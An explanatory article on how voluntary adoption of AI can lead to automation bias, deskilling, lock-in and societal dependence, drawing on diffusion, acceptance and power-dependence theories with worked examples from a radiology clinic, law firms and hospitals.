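# Dependence on AI: Voluntary Adoption, Automation Bias and Vulnerability

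## What it means for a society to depend on AI

A person or an organization, such as a hospital or government department, depends on artificial intelligence (AI) when losing an AI system would be damaging because they have no adequate substitute. Researchers who study the risks of AI ask whether a whole society could become dependent in this way, and how much it would matter. Societies already depend on electricity and a handful of payment networks, and mostly accept it, so dependence alone is not an objection to a technology.

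The worry about dependence on AI is largely about how it develops, which can happen without force, deception or manipulation (influence that bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning). A law firm lets a chatbot draft contracts because the drafts are good and cheap, and a ministry sorts benefit claims with a model because the queue is long. Each choice can be sensible on its own, but each may also remove a little of what people would need to carry on without the system, for example when a post stays empty or nobody updates a procedure. Together, these choices may lead to lock-in, where past adoption makes it too difficult to switch back or away even if another option would be better. The most far-reaching version of the worry is the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them in its institutions.

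### From use to vulnerability

For example, a clinic might take 200 chest scans a day and employ four radiologists to read them. It buys AI software that marks suspected tumours. At first the radiologists read every scan themselves and then glance at the marks. This is *use*, and the clinic barely depends on the AI. If the software stopped working overnight, the radiologists would make nearly the same diagnoses the next day.

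*Reliance* means acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it. After some months the radiologists stop reading the 150 or so scans a day that the software marks as clear, and spend their time on the other 50. Patients benefit if the software misses fewer tumours among the scans it marks as clear than tired doctors would.

Now suppose that the software does well on most patients but misses many tumours in lungs scarred by earlier surgery. A radiologist who skips those scans too is *overrelying*, which means relying on the system more than its accuracy on the task warrants. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the common definition of overreliance as adopting a wrong output or delegating when delegation is undesirable. A case can meet one part of this definition but not the other. A doctor who follows a tool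 that is right 99 times in 100 will sometimes adopt a wrong output, though her policy may still be the best available. The radiologist who skips the scarred lungs overrelies even on days when the software happens to be right. It seems better to judge the policy than the single case, though single cases are much easier to count.

Three years later, two of the four radiologists have retired and the clinic has not replaced them. It now takes 300 scans a day, of which the remaining two radiologists could read perhaps 100 without the software. The clinic has come to *depend* on the software, and this could have happened without anyone changing how they use it. Dependence is a matter of what the clinic could fall back on if the software became unavailable, such as spare staff, current skills or another supplier.

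The clinic is also *vulnerable* if serious harm could follow when the system fails, is withdrawn, makes errors that nobody notices, or is used by someone as leverage. A fallback is a staffed and practised way to carry on, such as an agreement with a nearby hospital that both sides have tested. If the clinic has one, an outage costs it money and makes for a difficult week. If it doesn't, an outage means that some patients learn of their cancer late.

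Overreliance and dependence can occur separately. A fully staffed clinic whose doctors approve all of the software's output without question overrelies on it but could stop using it tomorrow. Another clinic, whose software outperforms its doctors, may rely on it exactly as much as it should and still be helpless without it. A better version of the software therefore reduces overreliance, since its accuracy warrants more trust, but may well deepen dependence, because the clinic sees less reason to pay for spare radiologists. Ibrahim and colleagues make a related distinction between overreliance, a failure of judgement in a particular instance, and overdependence, a lasting habit of substituting the system's output for one's own judgement and learning. Such a habit can lead to dependence, but so can leaving the clinic's posts unfilled.

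### Automation bias and complacency

A trained doctor may accept a wrong mark partly for a reason that predates modern AI. In the 1990s psychologists working with NASA, the US space agency, studied how cockpit computers affected pilots' judgement. *Automation Bias* (1998), a study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, used the term for mistakes people make when they treat automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The pilot assumes the computer has looked, so he does not. Later writers use *automation bias* a little more broadly, for the tendency to favour automated output over contrary information or one's own checking.

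*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on the same research programme, distinguishes two errors that the bias produces. An *error of omission* happens when someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a tumour goes unnoticed because the software did not mark the scan and no doctor opened it. An *error of commission* happens when someone follows wrong automated advice, either without checking it against other information or despite what that information shows. A doctor who orders a biopsy of a healthy lung because the software marked a shadow makes this second error. The distinction matters in practice because a doctor can question a mark on the screen, but when the software misses something there is no mark to question. An aid that leads to these errors can still improve performance overall. In one of Skitka's experiments, people with an automated monitor missed more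 of the events it failed to announce than people without one, but scored better overall.

*Complacency* means paying less attention to a system that has worked well for a long time. It overlaps with automation bias, and writers do not always distinguish the two. Roughly, a complacent radiologist has stopped looking, whereas a biased one may look, see the conflicting evidence and still accept the machine's answer. Overreliance can also have other causes, such as time pressure. A doctor with thirty seconds per scan will rely too much on the machine however sceptical she is.

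Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), put these failures into a wider scheme. *Use* is when operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting automation that would help, which they said false alarms commonly cause. For example, suppose 5 scans in 1,000 show a tumour, and the software catches all 5 but also marks 5% of the healthy ones. That makes about 50 false alarms, so only about one mark in eleven is real, and doctors may soon learn to ignore them all.

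Their fourth category, *abuse*, complicates the idea of voluntary adoption. It covers designers and managers who automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. The clinic's owners chose the scan reader, but its radiologists may have had no say and its patients almost certainly had none. Anyone who calls adoption voluntary therefore needs to specify who made the choice.

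### Why the human backup weakens

Many organisations answer concerns about automation by keeping a person in charge who can step in. The psychologist Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation tends to destroy this person's ability to step in. The paper is mainly about chemical plants and similar industrial processes, with some examples from aircraft.

Bainbridge's argument starts from the two tasks left to the operator of an automated plant, which are watching the automatic controls and taking over when they fail. Taking over requires manual skills, which fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and in few moves, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so that the process swings around its target. After monitoring for long enough, an experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. Operators also need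 to know how the plant behaves. People retrieve such knowledge well only if they use it often, and they acquire it by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, skills which "later generations of operators cannot be expected to have".

He also lacks a feel for the current state of the process. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but someone who must take over within seconds can't do this. He also takes over when something has gone wrong, so the job requires more skill than usual.

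Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention on a source of information for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper problem is that if the owners installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good basis for judging which of its decisions to accept. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

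Bainbridge argues from mechanisms, with scattered studies in support, and gives no rate at which skill decays. She also named remedies, including a short period of hands-on control in every shift and practice on simulators. Where a process is simple and cheap to stop, she pointed out, it can shut itself down without an operator having to rescue it. Routine screening at the clinic could perhaps pause for a few days, but emergency scans could not. The pattern that carries over to AI is that a skill decays in those who have it and never forms in those who come after. Losing the ability to do a task unaided after leaving it to a system is usually called *deskilling*.

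Some deskilling is harmless. Few people mind that calculators have made them slower at mental arithmetic. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, differ from calculators in two ways: they are not yet reliably correct across the range of things people ask of them, and they affect capacities such as critical reasoning and writing, on which many other abilities depend. The second argument will matter more as models improve and the first weakens, but it is a conjecture about how far losing skill at one task weakens other abilities, and it needs testing.

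### Person, organisation, society

Proof that individuals lose a skill cannot by itself establish that a society depends on AI, because a larger group can have substitutes that its members lack. A radiologist who can no longer read a scan without software depends on that software. Her clinic may not depend on it if it employs a colleague who can still read scans unaided. Even if the clinic does depend on it, the country may not, because hospitals elsewhere have doctors to spare.

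Getting from one to the other takes further facts:

- whether enough other people still have the skill, and the time to use it
- whether many organisations run the same system, and so would lose it on the same day
- how long the function can wait
- whether anybody is still training newcomers to do the work unaided.

Ibrahim and colleagues focus on the second of these. In sectors such as health care, infrastructure and public safety, several organisations may buy the same AI system and so share its weaknesses. If a clinic's software fails, it can send its scans to a nearby hospital only if that hospital uses different software or still has radiologists.

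A society can also depend heavily on software that hardly anyone uses directly, such as the controls of a power grid, and no study of personal habits would reveal that dependence.

### How much AI people use

OpenAI said at a press briefing in late 2026 that its chatbot, ChatGPT, had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying (DoNews, *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, citing Bloomberg). In February 2026 it had reported 900 million weekly users. In the United States, 28% of employees say they use AI at least weekly, according to a study by the pollster Gallup and two partner organisations (Chalfant, 2026, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*). *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) found wide differences in adoption and trust across 37 countries.

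The number of people who use AI is a poor measure of how much they depend on it. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a US survey that also measured hours of use. In May 2026, 45.2% of employed adults had used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, for their jobs. But they used it for only 6.3% of the workforce's total hours, and it saved an estimated 2.2% of those hours. Averaged over the workforce, that is about two and a half hours of use in a forty-hour week, and less than one hour saved. These figures suggest that losing generative AI tomorrow would be mainly an inconvenience for the average American worker. However, the share of hours may be far higher in some occupations, and a survey of individual use probably misses systems that employers run in the background, such as the clinic's scan reader.

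### The official assessment

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) is the broadest official review of the evidence, written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It discusses dependence on AI under risks to human autonomy, which it describes as a capacity for self-rule. In its account, autonomy consists of authenticity (having values and motives that are one's own) and agency (the ability and freedom to act on them). Competence, the ability to understand, plan and regulate oneself, supports both, and deskilling and automation bias erode it. The report finds early evidence of deskilling and automation bias, including a clinical study of tumour detection and a large randomised experiment on people's failure to correct AI suggestions, and calls the research on critical thinking "nascent".

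They are much more cautious about effects on society as a whole. They report a suggestion that weakened decision-making skills could make people less able to oversee AI in critical sectors, and that individual effects could add up across economic and political systems until they cross some threshold. They judge these possibilities "highly speculative" and add that researchers lack methods to detect or measure such aggregate effects. The lack of evidence for a society-wide effect is therefore only weak evidence against one.

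Bengio and colleagues also note that people may hand work to AI because it is convenient and practical, which makes the problem awkward for policy. Any measure that forces people to do the work unaided takes away some of that benefit and runs against their incentives. One milder proposal they mention is the "reliance drill", in which an organisation occasionally tests its staff for overreliance.

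### What different kinds of evidence can contribute

A theory of adoption can explain how a clinic that makes a sensible decision about AI every year might still end up stuck with it, and a mathematical model can identify the conditions under which this happens. Neither shows how often those conditions hold. The natural way to study overreliance is an experiment in which the AI sometimes gives wrong advice, because when the advice is right, an observer can't distinguish people who followed it from people who reached the right answer themselves. To study deskilling, researchers let people work with AI, then take it away and test them. Such experiments can isolate a cause, but they typically last hours or weeks rather than the decades of a career.

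Studies of professionals at work are more relevant than lab experiments but less controlled, since a hospital that introduces AI may also change its staffing or mix of patients in the same year. Usage records show which tasks people hand over, but not whether they could still do those tasks themselves. Surveys can reveal motives and worries, though people are unreliable judges of their own skills. The closest thing to a test of vulnerability is a case in which a system failed or disappeared. Reports of such cases are a skewed sample, because an outage that did damage is far more likely to reach the news than one in which a backup worked.

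## How voluntary adoption can produce dependence

The clinic freely chose to buy its scan reader, and most theories of how technology spreads start from that kind of choice. The sociologist Everett Rogers described how a new product or practice moves through a population. Fred Davis, who studied office software, asked why some people take up a program and others don't. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how a long series of sensible choices can leave everyone stuck with one option. None of them set out to explain dependence, and each account needs something added to explain it.

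### How a technology spreads

Rogers's book *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) sorted people by how early they adopt, from a few "innovators" through the majority to the "laggards". A graph of total adopters over time then has an S shape: it climbs slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. In 1969 Frank Bass turned this into an equation, and Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, survey the many models that descend from it:

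dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Here *F* is the share of the population that has adopted by time *t*, and 1 − *F* is the share that has not. Each person who has not adopted does so at the rate *p* + *qF*. The constant *p* represents influences that don't depend on what others do, such as advertising or curiosity. The term *qF* represents imitation and grows with the number of adopters.

Suppose that *p* is 0.02 and *q* is 0.4 a year for an AI tool sold to law firms. These numbers are invented but not unusual. Firms initially adopt the tool at a rate of 2% a year, which rises to 5.4% once a tenth of them have it. The rate peaks at about 11% a year after roughly seven years, when 47.5% of firms have adopted the tool, and 90% have it after twelve and a half years. Doubling *q* to 0.8 brings the peak forward to four and a half years.

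AI may spread faster than older technologies did. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) cites a study by Phillips of one American college, where AI adoption outpaced the classical benchmarks by a factor of 2.34. A single college is weak evidence, and *Toward a new AI winter?* also notes that few researchers have built quantitative models of how AI in particular spreads.

In Bass's equation, *F* can only rise, and it approaches 1 over time. Full adoption is therefore an assumption of the model, so its forecasts aren't evidence that everyone will adopt AI. Langrené and colleagues describe a variant that subtracts a term for adopters who stop using the technology. If a tenth of the law firms using the tool drop it each year, adoption in the example levels off at about 77%.

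The quit rate is probably the most interesting number in that variant for studying dependence. Firms without a substitute can't easily quit, so the quit rate should fall as dependence grows. But it also falls when the product improves, and one can't tell from a low quit rate alone which has happened.

The spread of snowmobiles in Finnish Lapland shows how a technology adopted by a whole community can leave its members dependent on it. The anthropologist Pertti Pelto studied the Skolt Sámi, who lived mainly by herding reindeer. A schoolteacher in the region bought a snowmobile in the early 1960s, and by 1971 almost all of the 72 households in one community had at least one. A trip for supplies that took three days by reindeer sled took five hours by snowmobile. But the machines frightened the reindeer, which had fewer calves, and families slaughtered animals to pay for snowmobiles, petrol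 and repairs. The average herd fell from 52 animals to 12, and about two thirds of the households gave up herding. By then, snowmobiles had completely replaced skis and sleds for herding, so the remaining herders needed fuel and spare parts from outside.

Pelto's explanation of why the Sámi did not resist the snowmobile is close to the worry about AI. The community never had a chance to study the likely results and decide together whether to go ahead. The first buyers, who tended to be younger and richer than average, gained from buying, and nobody could stop them. However, Stammler argues in *Mobile Phone Revolution in the Tundra?* that snowmobiles did not transform life to the same degree among reindeer nomads in the Russian North.

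### Why a person adopts

Davis (1989) proposed in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* that two beliefs largely determine whether someone uses a program. *Perceived usefulness* is the belief that the program will improve one's performance at work, and *perceived ease of use* is the belief that using it will take little effort. His account became known as the technology acceptance model.

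Davis developed six questions to measure how useful people think a program is and six to measure how easy they think it is to use, then tested them in two studies with 152 users and four programs in all. In the study of current use, usefulness had a correlation of 0.63 with use, and ease of use 0.45. Usefulness therefore went along with about 40% of the variation in use (the square of the correlation), and ease of use with about 20%. In the other study, people predicted their future use, and the correlations were 0.85 and 0.59. Both studies relied on people's own accounts of their beliefs and their use, so all of these figures may overstate the link with behaviour. Davis's analysis also suggested that ease of use matters largely because an easy program seems more useful.

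Another study, Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw's *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (1989), lasted 14 weeks and found that perceived usefulness explained more than half of the variation in people's intentions to use a program. "Subjective norms", roughly what people think others expect of them, had no effect. Imitation could still play the large role that Bass's equation gives it, because a lawyer may copy a colleague whose results convince her that the tool works, without feeling any pressure to conform.

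Davis's model predicts that people will adopt AI quickly wherever they think it helps them, since a chatbot that takes requests in ordinary language requires very little learning. However, *Democratizing Generative AI for Sustainable Competitive Advantage* (2026) points out that acceptance theory developed around deterministic software, which always gives the same result for the same input. Generative AI is sometimes wrong, so users have to check its output. Checking takes work, so the tool is easiest to use for people who don't check. If ease of use encourages adoption, as Davis found, some of the keenest adopters may be people who rely on AI too much.

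Adoption in this model also depends on how useful the technology seems to the user now. A lawyer notices this week that a chatbot saves her an afternoon. She doesn't know whether using it will make her worse at drafting without it in five years, so that possibility has little influence on her choice.

### How early choices can lock in later ones

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, set out an early version of the model he published in 1989. The model covers technologies with *increasing returns*, which become more rewarding to adopt as more people adopt them. This can happen because experience leads to better versions, or because people benefit from doing the same as others. Arthur imagined an island where cars arrive before there is any rule about which side of the road to use. Drivers choose at random until one side happens to get well ahead, and then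 everyone joins it, whether or not it is the better side.

The model can serve as an illustration for AI if the two competing technologies are "work with AI" and "work unaided". Imagine newly qualified lawyers who arrive one at a time, in random order, and each choose a way of working for good. The more of them work with AI, the better the legal software gets and the more courses teach it. The more of them work unaided, the more mentors there are, and the more junior posts in which a beginner can learn. Half of the newcomers naturally prefer AI and half prefer to work unaided. If *a* lawyers already work with AI and *u* work unaided, a newcomer's payoffs might be:

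| | Work with AI | Work unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer who prefers AI | 15 + 0.5*a* | 10 + 0.5*u* |
| Newcomer who prefers to work unaided | 10 + 0.5*a* | 15 + 0.5*u* |

Suppose 30 lawyers have chosen AI and 20 work unaided. A newcomer who prefers to work unaided would get 10 + (0.5 × 30) = 25 from AI and 15 + (0.5 × 20) = 25 from working unaided, so she is indifferent. With one more AI user, she would choose AI. In general, she goes against her preference once AI's lead exceeds the strength of that preference divided by the gain per earlier adopter, which here is 5 ÷ 0.5 = 10 adopters.

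Once AI is 11 adopters ahead, both kinds of newcomer choose it and its lead can only grow, which is called lock-in. Until one side gets that far ahead, the lead moves up and down at random, like a running score of coin tosses. If the two sides start level, each has an even chance of winning, and it takes 121 newcomers on average for one of them to do so. If AI starts five ahead, perhaps because a supplier gave away a few free trials, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 73%.

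Lock-in also gets more expensive to reverse as AI's lead grows. When AI leads by 11, a subsidy of slightly more than half a unit is enough to persuade the next lawyer who prefers unaided work to work unaided. When AI leads by 100, the subsidy has to exceed 45 units. Arthur concluded that small taxes and subsidies, the usual tools of economic policy, lose their effect once a technology is far enough ahead.

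Arthur assumed that nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices, but AI suppliers do both. A supplier that expects lock-in has a reason to sell cheaply at first to build a lead, which would make lock-in more likely than in his model. However, both technologies can survive if the gains from further adoption run out, or if they suit different work. Arthur noted that two kinds of cotton-spinning machine shared the market into the 1920s because the less efficient one could handle a wider range of cotton. Similarly, lawyers working without AI might keep the unusual cases that AI handles badly.

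A larger difficulty is that lock-in in Arthur's model falls short of dependence, which requires the old option to lose value. His adopters never leave, so the 20 unaided lawyers keep working that way and unaided work never loses value. If AI disappeared, the next newcomer would find unaided work worth at least as much to her as it was at the start. If the 20 lawyers instead retire without successors, the value of unaided work to a newcomer who prefers it falls from 25 to 15, even assuming she can still do it with nobody left to teach her.

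### Competition between firms

Unlike Arthur's adopters, firms compete with each other. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists competitive pressure and coordination failures among the "amplifiers" that make every kind of AI risk worse. A simple game shows how they could worsen dependence.

Suppose two translation firms each make a profit of 6 (in millions) while their staff can still translate unaided. A firm that hands the work to AI and lets those skills lapse can cut its prices and take 4 in profit from a rival that doesn't. It also takes on an expected loss of 2 from outages, undetected errors and price rises by its AI supplier. If both firms do this, neither takes business from the other and both bear the loss. The first number in each cell is firm A's profit and the second is firm B's.

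| | Firm B keeps its skills | Firm B lets them lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps its skills | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| Firm A lets them lapse | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

Each firm earns 2 more by letting its skills lapse, whatever the other does. Both therefore let them lapse and earn 4, although each would earn 6 if both kept their skills. A binding agreement or a regulation would help, and both firms might welcome one. Neither manager has made a mistake, and both already know the risks, so more information about them would change nothing.

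The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. The main assumption is that competition passes all the savings on to customers. If each firm could keep savings of 3 when both use AI, both would earn 7, and there would be no trap. Customers gain from cheaper translation, so a bad result for the two firms might still be good for society.

Real firms can also use AI and pay staff to keep practising, an option the table leaves out. If practice costs 1 and removes the expected loss of 2, each firm does better by paying for it, and competition doesn't destroy the skills. If practice costs 3, firms let the skills go. Much therefore depends on how much it costs to maintain a fallback, and on whether a firm that drops it bears the loss when things go wrong.

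### What the standard accounts leave out

All three accounts, at least in their usual form, treat the adopter's own abilities as fixed. Bass's adopters are a share of a population. Davis measured what people believed about a program, not what they could do without it. Arthur's lawyer would have the same payoffs after twenty years of working with AI as on her first day. This simplification is reasonable for a new washing machine but much less reasonable for a tool that does part of its user's thinking, which is why some newer models let skill decline as people delegate.

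Researchers who use these accounts have tended to treat adoption as success. Critics call this the "pro-innovation bias", and Rogers complained of it for more than two decades. Introducing a collection of diffusion research in 2011, Vishwanath and Barnett wrote that most studies still ignored the possibility that people reject an innovation, and paid little attention to how they give one up. They noted that agencies and companies that want a product to spread have often funded diffusion research. Few researchers studied what happened after adoption. In 1968, Rogers found that only 38 of the field's nearly 1,500 publications dealt with the consequences of innovations.

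Standard accounts of adoption leave out the harm from losing the ability to work without the technology. Suppose a clinic that uses AI software can save $100,000 a year by closing a radiologist's post. Each year there is a 2% chance that the clinic will have to work without the software, which would cause $10 million of harm if the radiologist were gone, $3 million of it to the clinic and the rest to its patients. The expected harm is $200,000 a year, twice the saving, but the clinic's share is only $60,000, so closing the post makes financial sense for the clinic. A researcher counting adopters would record the clinic's purchase of the software but miss its decision to close the post.

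### The QWERTY dispute

The QWERTY keyboard is the best-known example of lock-in, but the example may be wrong. According to Arthur, Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in the 1870s to keep his machine's typing bars from jamming. Typists learned the layout, employers bought machines that used it, and teachers taught it, so it survived long after jamming had stopped being a problem. Arthur called QWERTY "manifestly inefficient" for modern touch-typing and mentioned a report that the Dvorak layout, invented in 1932, was 35% faster.

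Liebowitz and Margolis, in *The Fable of the Keys*, re-examined the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak. Three ergonomic studies they cite gave Dvorak average advantages of 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%, far below 35%. They also looked at the period when QWERTY first became dominant, when it had to compete with other layouts, and concluded that it is about as good as any alternative. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, also call its inferiority a misconception, and say that a 1985 article by the economic historian Paul David did much to establish it. Langrené and colleagues still repeat the story as fact in their 2026 survey.

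The critics also argue, in an article on the website of the Independent Institute, an American think tank, that if retraining a QWERTY typist costs more than the benefit, staying with QWERTY is efficient and the market has not failed. This argument would apply even if Dvorak were slightly better. Someone could say the same of a law firm in 2035 that finds it too expensive to retrain its staff to draft without AI.

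Liebowitz and Margolis seem to have the stronger argument about keyboards, which weakens the case that markets commonly lock in bad technologies. It does much less to weaken the worry about AI, because people can depend on a technology that is better than every alternative, as they do on electricity. The retraining argument is also compatible with vulnerability. Staying with AI can be efficient for the law firm, given where it now stands, even if an outage would seriously harm it. A company that runs an AI system for its customers can also switch it off, whereas nobody can take the QWERTY layout away from people who have learned it.

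### Technologies that people give up

Many technologies attract users and then lose them, or never attract enough. In Bass's model, a product can fail because it has too few early adopters or because too few others imitate them. Arthur expected history to contain a "fossil record" of discarded technologies, some of which might have been as good as the winners if they had been developed as much. Steam cars were one of his examples.

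Organisations could also abandon AI tools soon after buying them. The full title of *Toward a new AI winter?* refers to "chaotic boom-bust cycles" in the spread of innovations, and in a bust many organisations would drop their new tools. This is a good reason not to treat rapid adoption as a forecast of dependence.

An AI tool is easier to give up soon after adoption than after years of use. A law firm that cancels its drafting tool after six months still has lawyers used to drafting without one, but after fifteen years it may have hardly any. Early abandonment shows that adoption was reversible at that stage, as one would expect if dependence builds up slowly. A late bust in the AI industry could be the most damaging outcome, because suppliers would go out of business when their customers no longer had the old skills.

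### How deeply organisations use AI

The best-supported objection concerns speed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) regard advanced AI as a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in capabilities, will limit how fast it transforms society. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through clinical trials that take years. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor make the stronger claim that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, the spread of AI lags decades behind its invention.

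If they are right, societies have longer to notice growing dependence than the number of AI users would suggest. However, the slow changes are also the ones that create dependence, as when the clinic left its radiologists' posts empty. Such changes take years to make and would probably take years to undo. Kapoor and colleagues do not treat slowness as a reason to relax, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI.

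The US survey of May 2026 that Nordqvist described fits their view reasonably well, since it found that many people used generative AI at work, but lightly on average. The survey covered individuals, though, and an organisation can change more or less than its staff's habits suggest. For example, a firm whose lawyers all use a chatbot for half an hour a day may still be organised exactly as it was in 2020.

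*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) calls these two things "user adoption" and "workflow substitution". Its example is the AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and writes the doctor's notes. By its account, individual doctors took up scribes within months, while institutions needed 18 to 24 months to reorganise how they produce records. These figures are rough and cover only one kind of software, but two years is far less than decades. Hospitals may reorganise their paperwork much faster than the way they diagnose patients, since a mistake in the notes is usually easier to correct.

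A better test of how deeply organisations depend on AI would be to ask what they have stopped doing: whether they still train newcomers to do the work unaided, how many posts they have closed, and when they last ran the process without AI. Measuring hours of use can't replace these questions, because an airline might use AI for a tiny fraction of its staff's hours and still be unable to fly without it, if those are the hours in which it assigns crews to planes.

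## Why dependence can be a vulnerability

An airline that can't assign its crews without AI gives whoever controls that AI some power over the airline. How much power depends largely on the airline's alternatives. Sociologists and political scientists worked out much of this reasoning in the 1960s and 1970s for relations between people, companies and countries.

### Power as the other side of dependence

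The sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power is a feature of a relationship, so it makes little sense to call someone powerful without adding over whom. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome. B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants something that A can grant or refuse, and falls as B finds it easier to get elsewhere. His central claim is that the two are equal:

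power of A over B = dependence of B on A

The same holds in the other direction, so if each side needs the other, each has some power over the other. Emerson did not specify how wanting something and lacking alternatives combine to determine dependence, so the equation predicts which way power will shift but not how far.

Emerson illustrated this with two children, A and B, who are each other's only playmates and take turns fairly. A third child moves into the neighbourhood and gets to know A but not B. Emerson predicted that A would slowly come to dominate B. B has lost no skill and needs A as much as before, but A now needs B less.

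Emerson thought that lopsided relationships tend to change, and he described four ways to even them out. A hospital that depends on one AI supplier could decide that it cares less about fast results. It could find a second supplier, or keep enough staff to manage without the supplier. It could make itself more valuable to the supplier, perhaps as a famous customer that other hospitals copy. Or it could bargain jointly with other hospitals so that the supplier can't turn to another buyer, an approach Emerson illustrated with the organisation of labour.

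He also described "cost reduction", in which the weaker side changes its values until giving in no longer hurts. This leaves the imbalance as it was. Managers who persuade themselves that human radiologists were never much good will feel less dependent on the software, but they will be no better able to cope if it stops working.

The theory covers people and groups, and ordinary software makes no demands on anyone, so the power belongs to the company that can withdraw the software or to a government that can order the company to do so. A hospital that runs an AI model on its own machines may depend on it just as heavily without being in a supplier's power.

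### What a substitute is worth

Suppose a hospital reads 100 scans a day with AI. Without the AI it could read 60 a day if it had kept all its radiologists, but only 35 if it had cut posts. On an ordinary day it reads 100 either way, so its output figures don't reveal the difference. When the software fails, the number of scans left unread is:

(100 − scans read per day without AI) × days until a replacement works

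| Days until a replacement works | Unread scans, staff kept | Unread scans, posts cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 65 |
| 5 | 200 | 325 |
| 60 | 2,400 | 3,900 |

The time it takes to replace failed software matters as much as staffing. A hospital that has cut posts but can connect another supplier's software in three days leaves 195 scans unread, slightly fewer than a fully staffed hospital that needs five days. Restarting a crashed program may take hours, but buying, testing and connecting a rival product could take months. Training a new radiologist takes around a decade, counting medical school, so cutting posts is probably the slowest change to reverse.

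The backlog also outlasts the failure. If the hospital can read 110 scans a day once the software returns, and 100 new ones arrive each day, the backlog shrinks by only 10 a day. After a five-day failure, the fully staffed hospital needs another 20 days to catch up, and the one with fewer staff needs more than 32.

How much harm this does, and how much a modest difference in staffing matters, depends on how many scans are urgent. If 30 scans a day are urgent, the hospital can read all of them even after cutting posts, and the rest can wait. If 50 are urgent, a fully staffed hospital can still read them all, but one that cut posts leaves 15 of them unread every day.

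The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye made a related distinction between *sensitivity* and *vulnerability* in *Power and Interdependence* (1977), a book about relations between countries. Sensitivity is how much an outside change harms a country before it adjusts its policies. Vulnerability, in their narrower sense, is how much the change still harms it after the country adjusts. Two countries that each import 35% of their oil may be equally sensitive to a price rise, but if only one can switch to domestic supplies at moderate cost, the other is more vulnerable.

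A hospital with its full staff of radiologists might look much like one without it on the first morning of an outage, because the extra radiologists are busy with other work. By the third day, they would be back to reading scans. So chaos on the first day is weak evidence of vulnerability in Keohane and Nye's sense. The number of scans the hospital reads after a week would be more informative.

### Four ways to come to harm

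The simplest danger is interruption. The software may crash, an attacker may disable it, or the supplier may go bankrupt. This can happen without anyone intending to harm the hospital. A good fallback prevents most of the disruption. If a neighbouring hospital with different software can take 40 scans a day, the fully staffed hospital has no shortfall, and the one that cut posts is 25 scans short.

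A supplier can gain leverage over a customer just by threatening to cut off service. Suppose each unread scan costs the hospital $100. With all its staff, the hospital would pay up to $4,000 a day to keep the software, and after cutting posts it would pay up to $6,500. The cuts therefore raise the most the supplier could charge by $2,500 a day, which the hospital should weigh against the wages it saves. The supplier might not be able to charge that much, because it needs customers too and may face rivals or be bound by a fixed contract. Some demands aren't about money. For example, a government could press a supplier to cut off customers in another country.

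Emerson thought power exists whether or not anyone uses it. The philosopher Philip Pettit goes further, arguing that unused power can already make people unfree. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defined domination as subjection to someone else's arbitrary power to interfere, even if they never do. The usual example is a slave whose kindly master lets him do as he likes. In an interview published by Persuasion, Pettit said Thomas Jefferson disliked factories because he thought workers had hardly anywhere else to go, which put them under their employer's will. Applied to AI, Pettit's view implies that a hospital with no alternative to its supplier may already have lost some freedom, even if the supplier never raises its prices.

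Some power over others is unobjectionable, however. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who gives players orders with their consent and for their benefit. Bales reserves "domination" for illegitimate power. He leaves open what makes power illegitimate, but suggests that it matters whether the holder could use it against the interests of the people under it. A long contract that a court will enforce may therefore remove much of the domination, even if the dependence remains.

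A shared error is dangerous because the system keeps running despite it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) share Ibrahim and colleagues' concern about institutions that rely on the same models in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. Suppose ten hospitals use ten different programs, each with a 10% chance of developing a serious hidden fault in a given year. If the faults are independent, the chance that at least one hospital has a fault is 65%, and the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. If they all use the same program, the chance of any fault drops to 10%, but a fault affects every hospital. The expected number of affected hospitals is one a year in both cases.

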